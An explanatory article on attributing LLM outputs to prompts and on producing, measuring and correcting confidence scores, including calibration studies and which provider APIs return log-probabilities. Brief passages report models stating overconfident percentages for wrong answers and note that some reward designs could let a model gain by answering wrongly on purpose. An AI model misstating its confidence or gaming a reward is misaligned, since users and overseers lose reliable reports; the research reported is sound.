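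The test in which Tan and colleagues altered high-scoring tokens provides some evidence of faithfulness, but they counted an error as removed once the model preferred any other token, even a wrong one. They suggest that developers rewrite the high-scoring parts of a prompt, but did not test whether this produces correct answers.

They also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures. These models corrected most of the errors, and the words that stated the constraint now counted against the wrong token. Part of this change follows from arithmetic, since the scores roughly add up to the difference between the two logits and their total has to fall when a model comes to prefer the right token. The map also shows where in the prompt the change occurred.

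Other developers can try the method with Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, which has a web page where they can choose the two tokens and explore the graph. It does not include the prompts or failures from the experiment, so outsiders cannot use it to check the original verdicts.

### When the model reasons before answering

Tan and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning for every test except GAIA2, because the reasoning makes the source of an error harder to locate. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 received the same labels as before. In four others, the reasoning led the model to a different error, and in the remaining case the model never stopped writing.

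A map that connects the answer directly to the prompt misses any influence that passes through the reasoning. Suppose a prompt gives the price of a ticket, the number of friends going and the value of a voucher. The model writes "Four tickets cost £20" and then answers "They pay £17". The direct map might highlight only the voucher.

| Source | Direct influence on the reasoning | Direct influence on the answer | Total influence on the answer |
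|---|---|---|---|
| "Tickets cost £5." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "Four friends are going." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "They have a £3 voucher." | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning: "Four tickets cost £20." | | 0.7 | |

The last column uses a remedy from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Its graph connects pieces of text, not layers of the model. For each piece that the model writes, the method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If A(t, i) is the resulting direct influence of piece i on piece t, the total influence is

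T(t, i) = A(t, i) + Σₖ A(t, k) T(k, i)

The sum covers every piece k that the model wrote before t. The ticket price has no direct influence on the answer, but it accounts for 0.5 of the reasoning sentence, which accounts for 0.7 of the answer, so the ticket price's total influence is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

To measure the gain, the paper used arithmetic word problems with extra lines that read "Unrelated sentence." A good map should divide its score fairly evenly among the original sentences. If there are four, an equal share is 25%, and a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%. The paper compared direct and traced maps for five attribution methods and four models. Tracing improved coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. The gains were largest for methods that remove or replace text. With Qwen 3 4B, for example, tracing raised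 the coverage of ordinary sentence ablation from 0.19 to 0.44. The best coverage was 0.64, which means that more than a third of the original sentences still got too much or too little of the score.

The extra lines were easy to ignore, and an even split is only a guess at how the model uses a problem. Deletion tests avoid both assumptions and showed a smaller gain. On the same problems, tracing improved faithfulness in all 40 tests, by 16% on average.

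The rescaling makes the map less useful for debugging. It removes negative scores, which Tan and colleagues looked for in the comma case, where "commas" should have counted against the error. And because the prompt's shares always add up to 1, the map looks just as complete when the model has relied mostly on facts it learned in training.

### Whether the displays help people

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested whether non-specialists could use such displays. ELIA is a web application that shows attribution heatmaps from Inseq, a plot that compares a prompt with known kinds of task, and a graph of the model's internal features. A second AI model writes an explanation of each display. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used all three displays.

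The heatmap received the lowest score for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5, and students described it as confusing. Novices still averaged 95% on the comprehension questions and experts 100%, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA lowered the barrier for beginners. The study cannot establish this, because nobody answered the questions without ELIA and the questions may have been easy. The students also often relied on the person running the session for help.

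The written explanations were not fully reliable either. ELIA checks their statements against the underlying scores, partly with the same AI model that wrote them. Of 204 statements about heatmaps, 181 passed, so about one in nine failed. A beginner who finds the heatmap confusing would have trouble noticing which statements are wrong.

Neither ELIA's study nor the Sequence Salience case studies compared debugging with and without a map. Yin and Neubig's experiment included a condition without a map, but the participants had no fault to repair.

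*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind with AI agents in place of developers. Each agent read a transcript of a model behaving unexpectedly and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal states. The researchers knew the right answers because they had made each edit and collected 30 new responses. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions over reading the transcript alone.

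The tools' output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Attribution methods, which the experiment did not include, might do better because they are meant to score that link. The way Karvonen and colleagues obtained their answers is also useful for debugging prompts. The developer in the quiche case ran the corrected prompt once, but when software picks tokens at random, one good answer can be luck. Comparing thirty responses from before an edit with thirty from after it shows how much the error rate has changed.

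## How confidence scores are produced

Attribution shows what influenced an answer, but a reader deciding whether to rely on the answer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the usual ways of producing this estimate into three groups: reading the probabilities the model gave its tokens, comparing several answers to the same question, and asking the model to state its confidence. A developer with access to the model's internals can also train a classifier on them.

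### Generation probabilities

Because the product of an answer's generation probabilities shrinks with length, a tool may average the log-probabilities instead. Converting that average back into a probability gives the geometric mean. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.71:

(log 0.9 + log 0.5 + log 0.8) / 3 = −0.34, and exp(−0.34) = 0.71

In June 2025 Google's reference for its programming interface listed this average log-probability as a ready-made field for each answer.

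The mean has its own weakness, which is that many easy tokens can hide a doubtful one.

| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

If the token at 0.2 in the last row is the year in a sentence about a battle, the mean of 0.91 mostly reflects the other words and could lead a reader to trust an uncertain date. A display could report the lowest value instead, but then one unusual adjective would make a sound answer look doubtful.

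Similar choices arise for single words. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to shade words, so they removed punctuation, averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens within each word, and showed one minus the resulting probability as the word's uncertainty. Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.99. Averaging gives an uncertainty of 29%, while using the probability of the whole word, 0.36, would give 64%. The averaged figure is lower because the rest of the word is easy to predict once the model has written "un", and the high probabilities of those later tokens raise the average.

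Some tools use entropy, which takes the alternatives into account as well as the chosen token. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others, the entropy is 2.65 nats, although the top probability is the same.

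### Why a low value may be harmless and a high one wrong

A model that names a new variable in a program has many good names to choose from, so it can't give any one of them a high probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, point out that a programmer may take the low probability for a sign of error. The same happens when there are several correct ways to write a function. In one of their examples, the generated code has 1 where it needs −1, but highlighting by generation probability marks the function's name, which may be good, and draws attention away from the mistake.

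But the choice of name sometimes matters. In another task, OpenAI's Codex model named a function "is_ugly" when the task required "isUgly", and the program could not pass its tests until someone changed the name. The probability of a name reflects how many alternatives the model had, not whether the rest of the program depends on that name. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore also tried highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

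A high probability can be just as misleading. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a phrase about the weather, which may be very predictable as English but unrelated to today's weather. Google's *LogprobsResult*, a reference page for programmers, says that a low log-probability can indicate a hallucination. Text with a low log-probability is therefore worth checking, but a high log-probability does not rule out a hallucination.

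Log-probabilities show which words the model could have chosen and how much more likely one was than another, but not which part of the prompt, or which fact learned in training, determined the choice. When Google made them available to its cloud customers, however, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another.

### Agreement between samples

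Another drawback of using the probability of an exact text is that a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose software asks a model for the capital of France ten times and gets "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" four times and "Lyon" twice. No single text has a share above 0.4, yet eight of the ten answers name Paris.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before computing the entropy:

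over texts: −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.05 nats

over meanings: −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 nats

The 0.55-nat difference comes entirely from wording. When the model's probabilities are available, the software can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers.

A second model groups the answers by checking whether they imply each other, given the question. "Paris" and "It is Paris" do, so they go in the same group. "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but "Paris" does not imply anything about the river. A strict checker therefore puts these two in separate groups, which raises the entropy even though both answers name the same capital. A lenient checker can make the opposite mistake and group two recommended doses that differ by one digit.

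The method requires generating ten full answers instead of one, then comparing their meanings. If all ten differ in meaning, the comparison takes 90 checks, two for each of the 45 pairs. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model's long-run share for "Paris" is 0.8, the share in a set of ten will typically be off by about 0.13.

The simplest score to show a user is the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, here 80%. An entropy of 0.50 is harder to interpret, because it does not mean a 50% chance of error and its maximum depends on the number of samples (2.30 nats for ten). Both scores also depend on how the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 0, the ten answers will be nearly identical and the entropy close to zero, whatever the model's probabilities were.

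Agreement between sampled answers can only reveal errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model has learned that the capital of France is Lyon, it may answer "Lyon" ten times and get a perfect score. Correct answers can also disagree when a question has many of them. Ten requests to name a French city could produce ten different correct cities and the highest possible entropy. Sampling agreement therefore works best for questions with one short answer, where a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess.

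### Asking the model

The easiest score to obtain is verbalised confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to state its confidence from 0% to 100% along with its answer to a medical question. They also had it reason step by step, because earlier research suggested that this makes the stated number more accurate.

When a model states that it is 90% confident, it generates that number the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in the calculation ties the number to how often such answers are right, or to the probabilities with which the model generated the answer. A model can write a name with a probability of 0.4 and then state that it is 95% sure. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often stay overconfident even when they are wrong, and kept such cases in their experiment because real users encounter them too.

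The stated number can also vary between runs. If a model writes 90% in six runs out of ten and 70% in the other four, the average of 82% is a steadier estimate than the number from any single run. But averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so if a model is consistently twenty points too confident, the average will be too.

Self-evaluation replaces the request for a number with a yes-or-no question. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the next token. Suppose the model gives 0.56 to "True", 0.14 to "False" and the rest to other words. The score is then

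0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in 2022 and found that it worked better when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. The model can see from those samples which other answers it might have given. A developer without access to log-probabilities can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True", though this takes more runs.

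Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. A model may struggle to find the factors of a number but multiply two proposed factors correctly. Checking helps less with a remembered fact, because the model checks the claim against the same memory that produced it.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute on the way to the next token. To turn them into a confidence score, a developer collects questions with known answers, lets the model answer them, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves the activations from one layer at the end of each answer. A simple classifier then learns weights w and a constant b:

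score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The score is the sigmoid of w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a bias. With h = (1.2, −0.5), w = (1, 0.8) and b = 0.2, the sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. A real list of activations has thousands of entries. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to produce the activations anyway.

Brink and colleagues used the same technique to tell whether an answer came from a supplied text or from training. The label determines what the classifier learns, but the classifier may learn something easier than the developer intended. Suppose the model gets 90% of the geography questions right and 30% of the chemistry questions. A classifier that only recognises the subject can score every geography answer 0.9 and every chemistry answer 0.3. It would do well on a test with the same mix of subjects, but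 it could not tell right geography answers from wrong ones, and its scores might be useless for law questions. A fair test therefore needs questions on subjects absent from the classifier's training data.

### Scores for individual claims

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong on one point. Villavicencio and colleagues give the example of a medical answer in which the model is confident about the general facts but unsure about a point on listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. A reader given one score for the whole answer could not tell which part was uncertain.

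Claim-level methods first have a language model rewrite the answer as separate statements. "She was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, each with Marie Curie's name in place of "she" so that it makes sense on its own. The software then scores each claim, for instance by asking the model about it or by checking how many other sampled answers support it. Comparing 20 claims with ten other answers takes 200 checks.

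Suppose the birthplace scores 0.98, the prizes 0.95 and the year 0.60. The average is 0.84, which estimates the share of claims that are true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.56. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the chance could be as high as 0.60. A single percentage beside the answer could stand for any of these, so readers need a label to tell which one it is.

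Splitting a response into separate claims can lose information. "The drug caused the rash" might become one claim that the patient took the drug and another that the patient had a rash. Both could be true and score highly while the causal claim goes unchecked. An important omission also gets no score, because there is no text to score.

Villavicencio and colleagues kept some of these connections. They used a framework by Freedman and colleagues that divides an answer into a central claim and arguments that either support or attack it. The model states a confidence for each part, and a formula adjusts the central score. One such formula, known as DF-QuAD, works as follows for a central claim at 0.6, a supporting argument at 0.8 and an attacking argument at 0.5. The support is stronger by 0.3, so the score rises by 0.3 of its distance from 1:

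0.6 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.72

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but every input is still a number that the model wrote about itself.

Confidence scores for a whole answer, its arguments and its individual words can contradict each other. Before their experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues compared the three scores side by side and discussed any question on which the scores gave clearly different impressions. An ordinary product has no such review, so its users could see a high confidence percentage above a paragraph full of words with low scores.

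### What the companies return

Generation probabilities exist inside every model that writes token by token, but the companies that run the strongest models now mostly withhold them.

OpenAI restricts access to log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get log-probabilities from either.

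Requests for log-probabilities have sometimes failed even where they are permitted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum in spring 2026, one developer tested four earlier models with reasoning switched off. All four returned the log-probability of each chosen token, but three, including GPT-5.4, gave a server error when the developer requested two or more alternatives per token, which an entropy calculation needs. A later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

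Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 and withdrew them for newer models within about a year. Google's *Content generation parameters* still had a section on them in December 2025, but the section was gone by July 2026. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probability requests to two Gemini 3 preview models had started returning an error that day. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that this was intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities.

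J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to developers who already used them. LossFunctionary found, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer Interactions interface has no setting for log-probabilities either. According to a forum reply, Google had simplified the interface to return one best answer. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, after the reply about 3.x models, so that reply does not establish whether the new model returns log-probabilities.

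Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software, but this route ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The request does not fail, so a developer who expects an error message may not notice at first. Anthropic recommends its own interface for full access to features such as citations and visible reasoning, but the page does not list log-probabilities among those features.

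| Model | Log-probabilities | Sampling several answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Repeat the request, without a temperature setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Repeat the request |
| Gemini 3.x | No | Repeat the request; 3.8 Flash ignores temperature |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, for existing users | Repeat the request |
| Claude, through OpenAI's software | No | One answer per request, temperature from 0 to 1 |

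For a reasoning model, the log-probabilities of the final answer are a poor confidence score. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes "cat" in 70% of runs and "ball" in the other 30%. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model just copies it, so the final word may have a probability of 0.99 in either case, which doesn't reflect the variation between runs. Switching the reasoning off makes the log-probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty again, but about a different and often worse answer.

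Repeating the whole request does capture that doubt, because the model starts its reasoning again in each run. Agreement between the sampled answers is therefore the natural substitute when a company returns only text, although a long chain of reasoning makes ten runs expensive. Developers also have less control over sampling than they used to. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* says that the service ignores the temperature setting and does not support requests for several candidate answers at once.

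Verbalised confidence is available from any model. If a model doesn't expose its probabilities, a developer can also pass the question and answer to a second model that does. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research by Shrivastava and colleagues in which scores from such stand-in models were often better calibrated than the original model's stated confidence. But the stand-in may be weaker than the original model, so a low score could reflect gaps in the stand-in's knowledge. Activation classifiers require an open model, which developers can run on their own computers.

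### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in cost and access, and also in the errors they can detect. The table assumes ten samples.

| Method | Extra runs per answer | Access needed | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | none | Log-probabilities | Fluent misconceptions |
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | 9, plus comparisons | Text | Mistakes the model repeats |
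| Verbalised confidence | none or 1 | Text | Anything the model is overconfident about |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | Log-probabilities, or text with more runs | False beliefs used again in the check |
| Activation classifier | none after training | Internals and marked answers | Errors unlike those in its training set |

Vasconcelos and colleagues cite studies from early 2023 or before in which some alternatives to generation probabilities gave more accurate estimates. Those studies do not establish how the methods rank on current models. Villavicencio and colleagues, writing in 2026, chose their three methods because they were common and accessible, and left it to others to determine which is most accurate.

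The ranking of confidence methods on one test may also not hold on another. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong on each of two tests. On the first, 15 of the errors are guesses that change from run to run and five are fixed misconceptions. On the second, five are guesses and 15 are misconceptions. Sampling agreement can only catch errors that change between runs, so it could catch up to 15 on the first test but only five on the second, even though the model's accuracy is the same on both.

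If a test wrongly rejects long answers more often than short ones, the product of token probabilities will seem to predict errors well because it also falls with length. Developers therefore need to test a score on the kind of question their users ask, with answers marked by a method they trust. They also need to compare the score with actual accuracy, using a measure such as expected calibration error, before they present it to users as the percentage chance that an answer is right.

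## Measuring and correcting calibration

A confidence score of 90% is calibrated if about 90% of the answers given that score are correct. To check this, a developer needs a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a confidence of 60%, and 50 of them are right. A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model's points all fall on the diagonal. This model's points, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), are both below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident.

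Real scores take many different values, so software usually sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

In the example, this is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15.

Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose one bin holds 50 answers marked 91%, all of them right, and 50 marked 99%, of which 45 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although each group's confidence is off by nine points.

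### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average for all 200 answers is 0.255. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

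Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(q_right > q_wrong) + ½ P(q_right = q_wrong)

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 120 right and 80 wrong answers, which form 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 3,500 pairs, and the two tie in 4,600. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.60.

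| Labels on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Relabelling the groups 70% and 50% removes the calibration error but leaves the ranking unchanged. Marking every answer 60% also gives an ECE of 0, because 60% of all answers are right, but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Someone with time to check 100 answers would find 50 errors by checking the less confident group, and about 40 by picking at random.

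Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a small open model, OLMo 3, to state better-calibrated confidence. In two of three training runs, the trained model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. The Brier score improved because the original model had been extremely overconfident, but the new scores were almost useless for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

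### Three ways to correct a score

Recalibration converts raw scores into better-calibrated ones using answers that someone has already marked.

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a single number, the temperature, before softmax. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-4o's logits on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and found that a temperature of 4.1 gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.046. With only two options, that temperature would reduce a probability of 98% to 72%.

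Kumaran and colleagues say that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, but this is strictly true only with two options. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.60 on one question, with the rest split evenly among three others, and 0.55 on another question, with the rest on one other option. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 0.41 and 0.53, reversing their order.

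Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and works on any score, including one that the model states in words. It is often applied to the log-odds of the score:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log(q / (1 − q)) + b)))

The software chooses the a and b that make the marked results most likely. In the example, a = 0.47 and b = −0.19 turn 90% into 70% and 60% into 50%. A new score of 80% would become 61%. Dividing the log-odds by one number could also turn 90% into 70%, but it would then turn 60% into 54%.

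Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever accuracy falls as the score rises. For example, equal-sized groups marked 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% might be right 50%, 65%, 55% and 70% of the time. The middle two are out of order, so the software pools them, and the corrected scores are 50%, 60%, 60% and 70%. The method can fit any rising curve, but with few labelled answers it fits chance variation too, and pooling gives some answers the same score, which loses some of the ranking.

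Moon tested how many labels recalibration needs and found that most of the benefit came from the first few hundred. OLMo 3 gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 3 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining, so answering was better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Software applied that threshold to the model's self-evaluation scores. Without recalibration, the model lost 0.887 points per question on average. With 100 labels it lost 0.042, with 200 it gained 0.023, and with 2,540 it gained 0.036.

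### When a correction stops working

A correction is based on how often answers with a given score were right in one set of questions. Moon fitted isotonic regression on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, 12 versions of small open models answered an average of 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than if they had answered none. Fitting on PopQA and applying the correction to TriviaQA made the models too cautious, but they did no worse than if they had answered none.

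The same problem can arise between groups of users. Suppose answers marked 90% are right 95% of the time for beginners' questions and 60% of the time for specialists' questions. If each group asks half the questions, recalibration turns 90% into 77.5%, which is correct on average but too low for beginners and too high for specialists. A developer therefore needs labels from each group, and new ones after replacing the model.

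### Human-feedback training and token probabilities

Companies train language models on large amounts of text, then on people's judgements of their answers. By 2023, several studies had suggested that this second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, left token probabilities very poorly calibrated. Researchers then compared those probabilities with the confidence that models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in their answers. On three sets of factual questions, this verbalised confidence was usually better calibrated, often with half the calibration error.

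Much of the harm to calibration may be reversible. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature. Moon's own measurements on four families of small open models are consistent with this. Training on preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling brought both ECE and AUROC close to their values before the training, which suggests that the training had inflated the probabilities without disrupting their order.

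### Calibration of models from 2025 and 2026

Calibration now depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of stated confidence on school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and very hard questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam).

| Model | School mathematics | Graduate science | Humanity's Last Exam |
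|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence fell from 99% to 94% to 89% across the three tests, far less than its accuracy did. A low calibration error on easy questions may therefore mean just that the model is nearly always confident and nearly always right.

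The two DeepSeek rows suggest that reasoning before answering improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found the same for other models, and that models without reasoning training also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. More reasoning does not always help, though. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

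*ConfidenceBench* consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guesses with 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875. One person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

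*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found none of them well calibrated. The three best calibrated, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. Gemini 3 was second best at the task but had a calibration error of 0.27.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models as agents that searched a folder of financial documents. There were 41 questions, and each model answered each one three times. These are the results for two models when the folder also contained irrelevant documents:

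| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 6 | 17% | 0 | |
| 60–79% | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100% | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

With these bins, the ECE is about 0.10 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Nearly all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers fell in the top bin, so its scores did little to help a user choose which answers to check.

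Some of this overconfidence comes from the grading. Sánchez found that the grading software rejected correct answers in unexpected forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across the six models tested, 72% of the answers graded as wrong had a confidence of 80% or more. After provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Reasoning models often learn from tasks with checkable answers, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

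reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The model scores 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it states 90%. When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other penalties can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, the same answer would earn about −0.31 even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% would earn 0. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried such rewards and did not show models exploiting them on practical datasets.

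Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer.

| Confidence score | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
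| Token probability of the same answers | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier trained on the same answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers best despite their poor calibration, so they were a good candidate for recalibration. Training with the Brier penalty barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without it). On the other tests, it left a calibration error of 21 points, less than half that of ordinary training but still too large for a user to take the model's confidence percentage literally.

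Later methods build on this idea. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training led a model to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers without reducing its accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning.

### Whether models act on their stated confidence

A model that states 60% confidence may still answer when a mistake would be very costly. Wang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with ten models, including small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and set a penalty λ, up to 100 points, for a wrong answer. At confidence c, answering pays off on average if

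c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, which means c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer only above 50% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, above 91% when it is 10, and above 99% when it is 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. The last column shows what each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

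| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit the threshold | Actual score | Score with threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks the most consistent only because its stated confidence was often high enough to justify answering. Applying the threshold improved every model's score on this test, but all ten still scored below 0, the score for never answering. The gains came largely from declining to answer, and they do not show that stated confidence identified which answers were worth giving.

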